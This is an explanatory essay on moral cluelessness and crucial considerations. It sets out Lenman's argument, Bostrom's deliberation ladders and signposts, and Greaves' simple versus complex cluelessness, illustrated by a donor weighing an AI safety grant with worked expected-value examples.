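# Cluelessness and crucial considerations: choosing when long-run effects could go either way

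## Background: judging acts by effects nobody can foresee

In moral philosophy, cluelessness means wanting to choose the act with the better consequences but being unable to tell which act that is, because most of the consequences lie far in the future. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), by James Lenman, is the best-known statement of the problem, although G. E. Moore had worried about it in 1903. The problem is most serious for people who decide where to give money, or what to work on, by comparing how much good each option will do overall.

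Suppose a donor must decide whether to fund an AI safety project that aims to make advanced AI systems follow their developers' instructions more reliably. If the project succeeds, it may lower the risk that such a system causes a catastrophe. It may also make the systems easier to sell, which would attract investment and bring forward the arrival of systems too dangerous to control. The donor finds both effects plausible.

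### Credence, expected value and sign

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks it is as likely as not to rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. To get the expected value of an act, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the donor considers only two outcomes. In one, the project prevents harm as bad as 1,000 deaths, and she gives this outcome a credence of 0.6. In the other, it speeds up dangerous AI and causes harm as bad as 1,200 deaths, and she gives this a credence of 0.4. Compared with keeping her money, funding the project has an expected value of

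0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,200 = 600 − 480 = +120.

The sign of an act is whether its total effect, compared with the alternative, is good or bad. Given these numbers, she should expect a positive sign. But if her credence in the good outcome were 0.5, the same calculation would give −100, and the break-even credence is about 0.545. It is hard to think of evidence about a research proposal that would justify a credence of 0.6 and rule out 0.5.

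The donor can calculate correctly and still not know how things will go. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes two senses in which one act can be better than another. An act is objectively better, as far as consequences go, if its consequences will in fact be better. It is subjectively better if its expected value is higher, given the agent's credences when she decides. Given the donor's credence of 0.6, funding the project is the subjectively better act. If the project then hastens a disaster, funding it was objectively worse, even though she reasoned correctly.

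How much of the future a donor counts depends on what the donor cares about. An impartial altruist aims to make total consequences better and counts everyone affected, wherever and whenever they live, so a child born in 2300 matters as much as a child next door. Strong longtermism is the further view that, in today's most important decisions, the best option depends mostly on effects on the far future. A strong longtermist comparing two charities would look mainly at how each affects humanity's prospects over the coming centuries or millennia, and would treat the lives each saves this year as a small part of the comparison.

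Many people who fund AI safety interventions, meaning attempts to reduce the harm that AI systems might do, reason in this way. The donor's project is technical research. She could instead fund evaluation, such as testing before a model's release whether it can help an amateur write malware. Or she could fund policy work, such as drafting a law that requires developers to report accidents, or efforts to slow development, such as a campaign for an international limit on the computing power used to train a model. If she chooses one of these projects for the sake of future generations, she relies on a belief that its effects over a very long time will be good on balance.

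### Lenman's argument

Lenman aimed his argument at consequentialism. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives the standard statement of the objective version, on which the right act is the one with the best consequences. Those consequences include everything that follows from the act, however late, and Lenman's case starts from there. In outline it runs:

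1. Many acts, including trivial ones, change which people come into existence.
2. Those people act and have children of their own, so the differences spread through all later history.
3. The effects that an agent can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.
4. If consequentialism is true, the total determines whether the act was right.
5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether an act was right.

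The early steps are claims about biology and history. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a story that illustrates them. Johann Kühberger, the music director at Passau cathedral, told his successor, a priest named Max Tremmel, that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. This is hearsay, but the argument does not depend on its truth. Any witness would have called the rescue a good act, and every effect they could have foreseen was good. Mogensen adds that, if the story is true, the same terrible consequences follow from more ordinary events, such as the decision of Kühberger's parents to conceive him and any earlier decision that affected whether they met.

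Lenman's own example goes back further, to a bandit who raids a village in what is now southern Germany a century before the birth of Jesus and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who is an ancestor of Hitler. Shiller quotes the passage in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* and explains why such ancestry is unremarkable. The number of a person's lines of descent doubles with each generation back, so Hitler had on the order of 2^100 of them reaching to the woman's generation. That is vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the lines must run through the same people many times. Most people of that era who have any 20th-century descendants have Hitler among them, and a great many other people also owe their existence to the bandit's whim.

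In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) explain why ordinary acts have no less lasting effects than dramatic ones such as sparing a life. Someone who drives to the supermarket for milk very slightly slows or quickens other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Philosophers call an act identity-affecting if it changes who ever exists. Assuming that people produce one child each on average, MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably altered a conception if it alters the course of a total of 700,000 days in people's lives. They concede that not every trip for milk reaches that number within the day. But a small change to someone's Tuesday probably makes small changes to every later day of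 that person's life, and an act that slightly shifts a whole lifetime will, on average, shift the timing of one conception.

The donor's grant is clearly such an act. It moves researchers to new cities and changes who meets whom. So, besides any effect on AI, it changes who lives in the next century.

These differences are also much larger than the effects that prompted the act. Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road, which delays them both and, through them, many other people. If the delay leads to a different child being conceived, the consequences of stopping include everything that child does in a lifetime and the loss of everything the other child would have done. Many of those deeds will matter more than helping one person cross the road safely.

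The number of altered identities grows from one generation to the next, which counts against Moore's tentative suggestion that remote effects shrink until they make hardly any difference. J. J. C. Smart later compared such effects to the furthest ripples on a pond. Greaves uses a random walk to argue that we can't rely on the good and bad surprises to cancel out either. If each remote effect is an independent step of +1 or −1, with equal chances, the sum averages zero, but its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps the average distance is about 80. If the visible good of helping the old lady counts as +1, the chance that the total is positive is about 50.4 per cent after 10,000 steps and about 50.04 per cent after a million.

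Greaves agrees with Lenman that nobody can justify a credence much above 50 per cent that one act will in fact turn out better than another. But in the toy model the expected value of helping is still +1, however many steps one adds, and her reply to Lenman starts from that fact. She thinks the reply fails in "complex" cases, where people have specific reasons to expect good and specific reasons to expect harm.

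Shiller objects to an earlier step in the argument. If nature contains a lot of genuine chance, an act narrows down the set of possible futures rather than fixing one. If someone places the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles fairly, placing it there doesn't change the odds of drawing any card. The generations between the bandit and Hitler may have worked like a shuffle, so that sparing the woman altered the chance of Hitler's birth but barely changed the chance of somebody much like him. This is a serious objection to the picture of ever-growing effects, but it requires genuinely chance events to be ubiquitous, and physics has not settled whether there are any. Shiller also restricts the conclusion to routine acts. It is less clear that later chance events would cancel the effects of a grant made specifically to change the odds of a catastrophe.

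Lenman's argument also depends on late events counting as much as early ones. An economist who discounts future welfare by 1 per cent a year, purely because it comes later, would count a death a thousand years from now as about one twenty-thousandth of a death today. This would remove most of the problem. Mogensen sets such discounting aside, noting that most philosophers oppose it, and impartial altruism already rules it out.

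MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), a handout for an ethics course, presents the argument against consequentialism as a reduction to absurdity. When Hitler initiated the Holocaust, he changed who would exist on an enormous scale. If consequentialism is true, it is therefore nearly impossible to know whether he acted wrongly. But everybody knows that he did, so consequentialism is false. The handout also raises the more practical worry that consequentialism gives people no usable way to decide what to do.

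A consequentialist will want to reply that people should go by expected value, whatever the actual outcome. Lenman anticipated this reply. According to the handout, he held that a consequentialist could justify going by expected value only by claiming that it really does produce better results, which a clueless person cannot know. This objection has force against anyone who treats expected value as a rule of thumb for reaching the best outcome, but much less against someone who holds that acting rightly consists in acting on the best expectation one has.

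### Beyond consequentialism

Several of the philosophers who wrote on cluelessness after Lenman treated it as a problem for consequentialists in particular. Greaves sides with a minority, including Smart and Shelly Kagan, who think it applies much more widely. She argues that any plausible moral theory treats the goodness of consequences as one important factor in deciding and judging. Someone who believes that promises bind and that lying is wrong whatever the results will still care which of two ways of spending a Saturday or a fortune leaves people better off. If nobody has any idea which it is, that person can't weigh this consideration, though others remain. Greaves extends the point to prudence, since people who care only about their own lives also choose by consequences.

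MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the problem is worse for non-consequentialists. Most non-consequentialists hold that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to give them benefits of the same size. That explains why it seems wrong to drive over one person on a narrow path to reach five who are about to drown. But every trip to the supermarket changes which people come into existence, and so will cause some fatal road accidents and avert others, perhaps thousands of each over time. A consequentialist can set the deaths averted against the deaths caused, but equal numbers don't cancel out for someone who gives harms extra weight.

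MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the point with a sealed box containing a pair of enchanted dice. Whoever shakes the box gets a dollar. If the roll is below average, a life is saved, and otherwise somebody dies. Non-consequentialists ought to refuse the dollar, and MacAskill and Mogensen contend that leaving the house is closely analogous to shaking the box. On their argument, anyone who consistently accepts the usual constraints on harm should therefore do as little as possible for the rest of their life.

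MacAskill and Mogensen present this result as absurd and look for a way to avoid it. One could deny that a person does harm when the chain of causes runs through other people's free choices, but they consider this reply and reject it. A non-consequentialist who accepts the reply escapes paralysis, but she still faces Greaves's milder version of the problem as long as she thinks she has some reason to benefit others. MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future. That duty can only guide someone who can tell which acts improve the future, and the donor cannot.

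Non-consequentialists keep one advantage, which is that they can condemn the Holocaust without a forecast. They can say that murder wrongs its victims whatever happens afterwards. This is not much help to the donor, who breaks no promise and violates nobody's rights whether she funds the project or keeps her money. She wants to give in order to do good, so even if her moral theory allows other considerations, she has little besides consequences to base this decision on.

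## Bostrom's crucial considerations and the problem of sign

A donor who decides by consequences will try to think of everything that affects them, but she may still miss the fact that matters most. Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed this danger in his July 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. He gave the talk at a conference on effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

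Bostrom began with the example of a walker in a forest who has a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. She is refining her bearing and working out how much water she can pour away without running out. Then she looks more closely at the compass and sees that the magnet has come loose. The needle may be pointing in any direction, so her careful readings were useless.

Bostrom gave two informal definitions of a crucial consideration. The first is a consideration that would overturn our conclusions about how to direct our efforts if we took it into account. The second is an idea or argument that might reveal the need for a major change of direction or priority, rather than a minor course adjustment. He also gave a more precise definition for utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. For them, a crucial consideration radically changes the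 expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal, such as making AI safer.

The donor's invented figures, which gave her AI safety grant an expected value of +120, show the difference between adjusting and overturning. If a reviewer persuades her to lower her credence in the good outcome from 0.6 to 0.58, the expected value falls to +76 and she still funds the project. But suppose she learns that faster AI development would do twice the harm she had assumed, as bad as 2,400 deaths instead of 1,200. Then the sum is

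0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 2,400 = 600 − 960 = −360,

and she should keep her money. The definition for utilitarians also covers changes that leave the sign alone, since a subgoal that turns out to be a thousand times more valuable than anyone thought will also change people's priorities. The reversals of sign are the more troubling cases, because someone who has missed one is working hard to make things worse.

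According to the EA Forum's entry *Crucial consideration*, Bostrom introduced the term before the talk, in *Technological revolutions* (2007), a book chapter on the ethics of new technology. The chapter says that our noblest efforts may be pushing the world the wrong way, because "around the corner lurks some crucial consideration" that we have ignored. His précis *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) makes a similar point with a historical example. Gutenberg's press produced Bibles and helped bring about mass literacy, but a few centuries later printers used an improved version of it to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*. Bostrom thought such cases might make people humbler about their ability to influence a technology predictably for the good.

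### The nanotechnology ladder

A single crucial consideration would be manageable, but Bostrom worried more about deliberation ladders, his term for sequences of crucial considerations about the same subgoal that push in opposing directions. In his playful example, a citizen deciding whether to vote concludes five times that he should go to the polls and five times that he should stay at home. His serious example was whether well-meaning people should try to get more funding for nanotechnology, here meaning the hoped-for ability to build things with molecular precision.

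1. Nanotechnology could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. They should fund it.
2. Armies and terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction, which might threaten humanity's survival. They should not fund it.
3. If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it, which is more dangerous. They should fund it.
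4. The advanced democracies are already ahead. Extra money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare for its dangers. They should not add funding.
5. Almost nobody is preparing, and nobody will start in earnest until a massive project is under way. A project that begins early starts from a lower level of technology and so takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare. They should push for it as hard as they can.
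6. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, and so could ubiquitous surveillance. Nanotechnology would not remove the dangers of AI. They should oppose extra funding.
7. Opposing the funding would antagonise nanotechnologists and make other scientists suspicious. A small group can hardly change a national budget, but it might persuade researchers to add safeguards. They should stop opposing the funding and befriend the scientists.

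Each step is reasonable given the ones before it. The argument about preparation time, which Bostrom took from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, is easier to accept with numbers. Suppose a project started today would take 30 years, while one started 20 years from now would take only 15, thanks to better tools. The early project delivers nanotechnology in year 30, five years before the late one. But if people prepare only while a project is running, the early start gives them 30 years to prepare instead of 15. The conclusion depends on a guess that nobody prepares before a project starts, and a modest amount of earlier preparation would weaken it.

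The argument about sequence assumes that humanity will eventually have to face both superintelligence and nanotechnology. Bostrom calls this assumption the technological completion conjecture: unless civilisation collapses or research effectively stops, people will develop every important capability that is possible. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of destroying humanity and nanotechnology a 10 per cent risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, with a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 0.8. But if getting superintelligence first meant rushing it, and the rush raised its risk to 30 per cent, the chance would be 0.7, and this eighth consideration would reverse the preferred order.

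Bostrom had used a similar premise in an earlier essay, *The World in 2050*, which the Foresight Institute quotes in *Fictional polymaths debate destructive nanotech*. In the essay, three invented characters agree that defence against nanotechnological attack requires greater-than-human intelligence, and they conclude that humanity should press on "with all possible speed". In the 2014 talk, Bostrom treated the idea that superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology as a reason to hold nanotechnology back, and he wanted AI itself to come a little later. Characters in a dialogue don't necessarily speak for their author, so this is weak evidence that he changed his mind, but it suggests how easily one premise can support different advice about speed.

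The last step on the ladder differs from the others because someone could accept it without changing her view of the sign. It keeps the claim that more money for nanotechnology would be bad, and adds that campaigning against the money would be a poor use of a small group's influence. So there is a little less confusion about the sign than the ladder suggests. Still, a person deciding whether to give money to a nanotechnology laboratory would have changed her mind five times by the sixth step, and Bostrom saw no reason to think that the series ends at the point where his audience tired.

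### Why utilitarians meet more reversals

Few people experience such reversals when they plan a career or bring up children. Bostrom suggested several reasons why reversals should trouble utilitarians more than people who want a healthy family, a successful career and some time to relax.

Billions of people have pursued ordinary aims and learned from the results, so no new discovery will overturn basic conclusions such as the need to eat to stay alive. Evolution may also have shaped human preferences to fit the opportunities that people can exploit. Utilitarians, by contrast, care about what happens billions of years from now and in civilisations far more advanced than any that has existed, and they have no experience of either. Their goal is also hard to state. If the universe might be infinite, for example, it is unclear how to compare infinite quantities of well-being, or how anybody could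 change the total.

The timing may also be unusual. Bostrom thought humanity might be fairly close to a pivotal point in its history, perhaps the arrival of superintelligence. People would then be close enough to see some of what will shape the future, but not what to do about it. Researchers may also be finding many crucial considerations in a short time because they only recently acquired the concepts needed to find them.

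If reversals are frequent mainly because the concepts are new, discoveries should slow as researchers work through those concepts, and a patient donor could wait until then. The lack of feedback is a more lasting problem. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can count malaria cases a year later, but a donor will never learn how her grant affected the year 3000.

Utilitarians face this problem more because of the reach of their concern than because of their altruism. Bostrom observed that ordinary people don't value a billion years of life a million times more than a century of it, or a thousand children a thousand times more than one. He notes in his slides that some versions of egoism share the utilitarian's difficulty in grasping the goal. An egoist who wanted to live for a billion years would also have to think about superintelligence. Any impartial altruist is in the same position as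 the utilitarian.

### Signposts

Bostrom begins his constructive proposal with an analogy to chess programs. A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it searches perhaps a dozen moves ahead and then scores the resulting position with a rough formula, a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. The score is a proxy for the chance of winning.

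An altruist can't trace the consequences of a grant to the end of history, so she needs a substitute for total value. Bostrom's first substitute is maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. By existential catastrophe he means human extinction or some other permanent failure to realise the good that humanity could achieve. He presents maxipok as a rule of thumb with exceptions. If some futures would be far worse than extinction, for instance, it might be right to accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to avoid them.

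Maxipok is still too abstract to settle what to do on a given day, so Bostrom looked for more concrete quantities, which he called signposts. A good signpost meets two conditions. First, people have strong reason to believe they know its sign, meaning whether they should want more or less of it. Second, it is "visible from afar", so people can tell whether a particular act would raise or lower it. Expected value meets the first condition perfectly, since everyone wants more of it, but fails the second because nobody can see which acts increase it. The number of people in a lecture room is easy to see and change, but it is hard to say whether a fuller room is better.

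Bostrom then offered some signs, which he called very tentative. He wanted slower progress in computer hardware. Faster computers would probably bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might also let people build it by brute force, without understanding what they were doing. He wanted AI itself to arrive a little later than it otherwise would, and the leading AI project to be well ahead of its nearest rival, ideally by many years, so that it could slow down at the end and add safety measures. He also wanted faster progress on the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligent system does what its makers intend.

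Bostrom also favoured international peace, the growth of effective altruism and the biological enhancement of human intelligence. He opposed faster progress in nanotechnology and, with less confidence, in synthetic biology and the computer emulation of whole human brains.

Bostrom had no answer on economic growth, and said that people who had thought hard about it disagreed. He was equally unsure about preventing disasters too small to threaten humanity's whole future, because a small disaster might lead people to build safeguards that later protect them from a large one. Even after a collapse of civilisation, one would have to ask whether the people who rebuilt it would be more careful than their predecessors.

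Bostrom's most striking example is a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list, which saves her colleagues the time of typing in every address. The list costs almost nothing, but it also helps computer scientists get more done, and its main effect on the long-run future may be to bring AI slightly closer. Bostrom said that she might well have made the world worse in expectation. This follows directly from the negative sign he gives to faster AI development, provided that the effect on AI outweighs everything else the list does, but he gave no estimate of that effect. The conclusion is absurd by common sense, and one could take it as a reason to distrust the whole method.

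The donor's grant exposes a weakness in signposts. Her project should speed up work on the control problem, which Bostrom favours, but it may also speed up AI, which he opposes. Signposts indicate whether each effect is good or bad, but not how to weigh one against the other. Chess masters chose the weights for chess programs after long experience of finished games, and the donor has no comparable experience of long-run outcomes.

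Bostrom suggested one way to compare the two effects in a conversation the following year, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy summarised in *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015). He thought that if 100 talented people joined AI safety research and another 100 joined AI development, the net effect would substantially reduce existential risk, even if faster AI development is harmful in itself, because the safety field was so much smaller. With invented figures, 100 more people would triple a safety field of 50 but add only 2 per cent to a development field of 5,000.

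This is a good argument for work that affects only safety, though it loses force as the safety field grows. It is less help to the donor, who worries that the safety research will itself make AI easier to sell. People in the field still dispute how often that happens. Bostrom also warned that funding a safe branch of bioengineering might lead other funders to move their money to a more dangerous neighbouring branch. An AI safety grant could have the same effect.

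### Testing Bostrom's advice

Bostrom told his audience that he had no crisp answer for people who suspect they have missed a crucial consideration. He offered six partial remedies but conceded that a new crucial consideration could show the last one to be wrong. It is worth checking whether the same is true of the other five.

Bostrom advised against acting hastily, especially in ways that nobody can undo. This is sensible when waiting keeps options open, but waiting can also close them. The argument about preparation time on the nanotechnology ladder is an argument for hurrying, and Bostrom said that if nanotechnology were about to wipe out humanity, one might want to try "the AI wildcard" as soon as possible. It is also hard to say which acts are irrevocable. If driving to the supermarket changes who will be born, then nobody can undo either the trip or a decision to stay at home. The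 advice must therefore be to avoid closing off important possibilities, but deciding which possibilities are important takes the same judgement that is in doubt.

His second suggestion was to fund more analysis to find the missing considerations. The analysis itself could do harm. Bostrom's list of areas where crucial considerations may remain includes information hazards, meaning true information that could cause damage if it spreads, such as a detailed account of how someone might misuse a technology. Research could also stop too early. If the donor is currently right but two undiscovered considerations would each reverse her conclusion, finding only the first will lead her to the wrong answer. She could just as easily be wrong now and one discovery away from being right, so this is not a general objection to research, but finding one more consideration doesn't guarantee a better decision.

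Bostrom also recommended that when a new argument seems to transform a project's expected value, an altruist should revise her estimate by less than seems warranted, because such arguments turn up every so often. In the donor's case, the news about faster AI lowered her estimate by 480, from +120 to −360. She would still fund the project if she accepted a fifth of that drop, which would leave her at +24, but would withdraw if she accepted half, which would leave her at −120. The break-even point is a quarter, but Bostrom did not say how much to discount.

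It is also unclear which arguments deserve the discount. If the donor applies it only to new ones, she protects whatever she happened to believe first. The case for AI safety was once new and radical, and someone who had discounted it heavily might never have considered the grant. Bostrom's slides include the phrase "quiescence search", a technique from computer chess that suggests a different approach. A program that scores the board in the middle of an exchange of queens will get a misleading result, so it keeps searching until the position is quiet. An altruist would similarly keep thinking until new considerations stopped reversing her conclusion, but because she can't see how many considerations remain, she has no way of knowing when that will be.

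The moral parliament is a method for handling doubt about which moral theory is true. Someone using it imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain, and she does what they would decide. Bostrom thought this fairly robust, in that it is unlikely to recommend anything crazy. But the steps of the nanotechnology ladder depend on facts and forecasts, so a parliament made up entirely of utilitarians would still change its vote from step to step. The parliament can let other theories take over when the utilitarian delegates don't know how to vote, but that too could go wrong if the utilitarians are about to discover that the vote matters enormously.

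Bostrom's fifth suggestion was to focus more on near-term and convenient objectives. Someone who is partly an egoist and partly an altruist might act on their egoistic aims while new considerations keep reversing their conclusions about how to do good, until those conclusions settle. If the aim is still to improve total consequences, Bostrom's own mailing list is a counterexample, because it served a near-term, convenient objective and may have made the world worse. The suggestion works better for people who value other aims for their own sake, which a pure impartial altruist does not.

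Finally, he proposed building up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, with more emphasis on the inclination to use powers well than on the powers themselves. This was the item he described as only "a reasonable guess". It could fail because a society that reasons and cooperates better may also develop dangerous technologies faster. One advantage over backing a particular technology is that wiser successors would be better placed to notice the mistake.

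### What someone expecting reversals should believe

None of this advice includes a number. If the donor expects further reversals, how confident should she be in her present view?

Suppose, as a toy model, that her arguments so far all come out in favour of the grant, and that she thinks three more crucial considerations remain for someone to find. Each has a 30 per cent chance, independent of the others, of reversing whatever the verdict is at the time. The present verdict is correct in the end if the number of reversals is even, so its probability is

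½ × (1 + (1 − 2 × 0.3)³) = ½ × (1 + 0.064) = 0.532.

With a 10 per cent chance of reversal at each step, the answer is 0.756. The break-even credence in her original calculation was about 0.545, so she should fund the project if the chance of reversal is 10 per cent and refuse if it is 30 per cent. The talk gives her no basis for choosing between these figures, or for assuming that three considerations remain rather than eight.

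A reader commenting on Bostrom's talk suggested that good calibration might be enough. If the things a donor calls 90 per cent likely happen 90 per cent of the time, she can find and support projects that she is 90 per cent sure are good. The same reader also saw a flaw in this, since someone may be well calibrated in one domain and badly calibrated in another. A donor's record of forecasting elections a year ahead may therefore not carry over to her forecasts about the next thousand years, which she can't check.

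Probability theory requires her to lower her estimate now if she expects the next argument to lower it on average. A donor who has worked through seven considerations and expects an eighth to push the other way should already have discounted her current view, perhaps almost to zero. A strict maximiser of expected value will act on whatever remains, however small. Others may reply that a remainder which depends on a guess about how many considerations are left gives no real reason to prefer one act to another. Bostrom spoke throughout of his "best guess", which suggests that he was willing to act on one, but he offered no argument that a donor in this position should do the same.

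## Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness

A donor's estimate may slightly favor one option, and how far she should trust it depends partly on why she is unsure. Greaves, writing two years after Bostrom's talk, distinguished two reasons. Sometimes people know nothing that would connect an act with one remote effect rather than another, which she calls simple cluelessness and considers harmless. At other times they know several things that point in opposite directions and can't tell how to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness and has no settled answer to it.

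Greaves drew the distinction while replying to Lenman, who had argued that consequentialists can hardly ever know whether an act was right. People normally judge an act by the effects they can foresee, which is reasonable only if the remaining effects would not reverse the judgement. Greaves calls this assumption non-reversal and looks for a version she can defend.

### Ripples and cancellation

One defence is Moore's suggestion that remote effects shrink. As time passes, he wrote, events depend increasingly on circumstances that would have been the same whichever act someone chose. The act's influence spreads into trifling changes over a wide area, whereas most things of great value or disvalue are concentrated, as the immediate effects are. The later differences will therefore probably be too small to outweigh a clear early one. Moore was more confident that people need some such assumption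 for their judgements of right and wrong to be even probable than he was that the assumption is true. Smart, who compared remote effects to ripples on a pond, had fewer reservations about the idea that they shrink.

Both men thought of an action's effects as fading over time. Greaves replies that changes in who is born don't fade. The birth of one person instead of another can make as much difference in 2150 as in 2030.

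A more tempting defence is that the remote effects are large but cancel out, because there are so many of them and they are as likely to be good as bad. Greaves's random walk, with its independent steps of +1 or −1, shows why this fails. Call the total after n steps S. The average of S² is n, because every squared step equals 1 and the products of different steps average out to zero. The typical size of S is therefore about √n, which is 100 when n is 10,000. The plain average distance from zero is a little smaller. According to MathWorld's *Random Walk--1-Dimensional*, it approaches √(2n/π) in a long walk, which gives

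√(2 × 10,000 / π) ≈ √6,366 ≈ 80.

One can check the idea by hand with four steps. Of the 16 possible sequences, 6 end at zero, 8 end at a distance of 2 and 2 end at a distance of 4, so the average distance is (8 × 2 + 2 × 4) / 16 = 1.5.

People probably believe that remote effects cancel because they look at proportions. A distance of 80 is less than 1 per cent of 10,000 steps, and after a million steps the average distance is about 800, less than a tenth of 1 per cent. Nearly everything cancels in that sense, but the uncancelled remainder keeps growing as remote effects accumulate, while the visible good of helping somebody across a road stays the same size.

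Greaves disagrees here with Dale Dorsey, who found the cancellation claim plausible while admitting that there was no evidence for it, and with Tyler Cowen, who thought it answered the worry at least for big acts. In the random walk, a big act reaches the same uncertainty as a small one, but only after more remote effects. If an act does a visible good worth 1,000 steps, the chance that its total effect is positive is about 84 per cent after a million remote effects, but only about 54 per cent after a hundred million.

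Greaves acknowledges that real effects are not independent, since one person's deeds have a lot in common. This generally makes the effects cancel less. If the 10,000 steps came in blocks of 100, with every step in a block going the same way, the average distance from the start would be about 800 instead of 80. Effects would cancel more only if later ones tended to undo earlier ones, and there is no obvious reason why a grandchild's deeds should compensate for a grandparent's.

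### Why symmetrical effects drop out of the sum

Greaves concludes that non-reversal fails for actual outcomes, but she defends it for expected value. Her argument there concerns the agent's credences and does not require actual effects to cancel out.

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, introduce an interview with her by imagining a customer who leaves a busy coffee counter and notices that her change is a dollar short. She can push back through the queue (act A) or accept the loss (act B). Either choice will alter who is born. Let D be a future in which a murderous dictator takes power in the 22nd century, and N a future in which nobody like that does. The customer has a credence p that A would lead to D and B to N, and a credence q that it would be the other way round. This possible effect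 therefore contributes

p × [V(D) − V(N)] + q × [V(N) − V(D)] = (p − q) × [V(D) − V(N)]

to the difference in expected value between A and B, where V is the value of each future. If p equals q, the contribution is zero, however terrible the dictator would be.

The same reasoning applies to every other effect of this kind. If F is the expected difference that the customer can foresee, such as the dollar and the annoyance of the people in the queue, then

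EV(A) − EV(B) = F + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × vᵢ = F,

where vᵢ is the difference in value between the i-th pair of possible effects, and every pᵢ equals its qᵢ. The customer can compare the two acts by their foreseeable effects alone, even though those effects are almost certainly a tiny part of what will follow.

An earlier argument by Fred Feldman seemed to rule this out. He held that people know even less about expected value than about actual value, because they would have to estimate each act's expected value over all later history. Greaves replies that they need only the difference in expected value between the acts. Similarly, two people standing on a hill can tell which of them is taller without knowing the hill's height.

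A more serious worry is that p and q can't be just approximately equal when the stakes are high. Say the dictator would kill ten million people, and the customer gives each of the two hypotheses a credence of one in a million. Then the expected deaths are −10 + 10 = 0. If she instead gave 1.1 in a million to the hypothesis that pushing through the queue leads to the dictator, the result would be one expected death, which matters far more than a dollar. Greaves therefore needs a reason to think the credences should be exactly equal.

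### The principle of indifference

She finds that reason in the principle of indifference, the rule that propositions which the evidence favours equally should get equal credence. If someone is about to flip a coin, and you don't know whether it is fair or how they will flip it, it seems you should have a credence of ½ in heads, because any other number would be arbitrary. Without some such rule, we could not criticise a customer who was 90 per cent confident that pushing through the queue would produce the dictator but admitted she had no reason to think so.

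Lenman saw that the reply from expected value depends on the principle of indifference, which he rejected. Many philosophers of science also reject it, because in its general form it leads to contradictions. Greaves gives the example of a bookshelf from which someone will take a book, where you know only that each cover has a single colour. The book is either red or not red, and nothing favours either possibility, so your credence in red should be ½. But the book is also either red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour, and nothing favours any of those, so your credence in red should be 1/5, which contradicts the first answer.

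One might reply that the principle applies only to natural ways of dividing up the possibilities. Greaves doubts that a list of colours is natural, since it is arbitrary whether turquoise counts as separate from blue and green. Continuous quantities cause more trouble, because there may be several natural ways to measure them. Suppose a 60-mile drive takes between one and two hours, so its average speed is between 30 and 60 miles an hour. Time and speed seem equally natural measures, but they give different chances that the drive takes less than an hour and a half, which requires an average speed above 40. The chance is ½ if all times in the range are equally likely, and ⅔ if all speeds are.

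Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, at least if one is generous about which propositions count as equally supported. But almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation, so this doesn't show that every restricted version is false. She thinks people can recognise cases where indifference is right, as with the coin, before anyone has worked out how to state the restriction.

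She also argues that people rely on indifference whenever they trust medical research. A trial's results alone don't determine what people should believe, because that also depends on what they should have believed beforehand. Statisticians often start from a flat prior, which treats all possible values of a quantity as equally likely. Suppose 7 out of 10 patients recover on a new drug. Someone who began with a flat prior over recovery rates should now expect the next patient to recover with a probability of 8/12, or about 0.67. Someone who began as pessimistic as if they had already seen 98 patients fail to recover should put it at 8/110, or about 0.07. Greaves argues that people who reject all indifference reasoning have no basis for ruling out the pessimist's prior, and so no grounds for following their doctor's advice.

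The medical argument is weaker than it looks because doctors can often start from known frequencies, such as how common a disease is, and large trials make the prior less important. If 700 of 1,000 patients recovered, the two estimates would be 0.70 and 0.64. The customer at the coffee counter has no frequencies to start from and will never collect any data about the 22nd century. The unexamined coin is a closer comparison, and most people find a credence of ½ compelling in that case.

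Applying the restricted principle to the old lady at the roadside depends on matching two stories. In one, helping her delays a stranger, who therefore conceives a different child, whose descendant becomes a tyrant. In the other, failing to help her leads to the tyrant in the same way. Nobody has any reason to associate a few seconds' delay with tyranny rather than with its absence, and Greaves thinks it obvious that one should have equal credence in the two stories. She makes clear that this is an appeal to intuition, but the alternative is to consider one story more likely when the two differ in no relevant respect.

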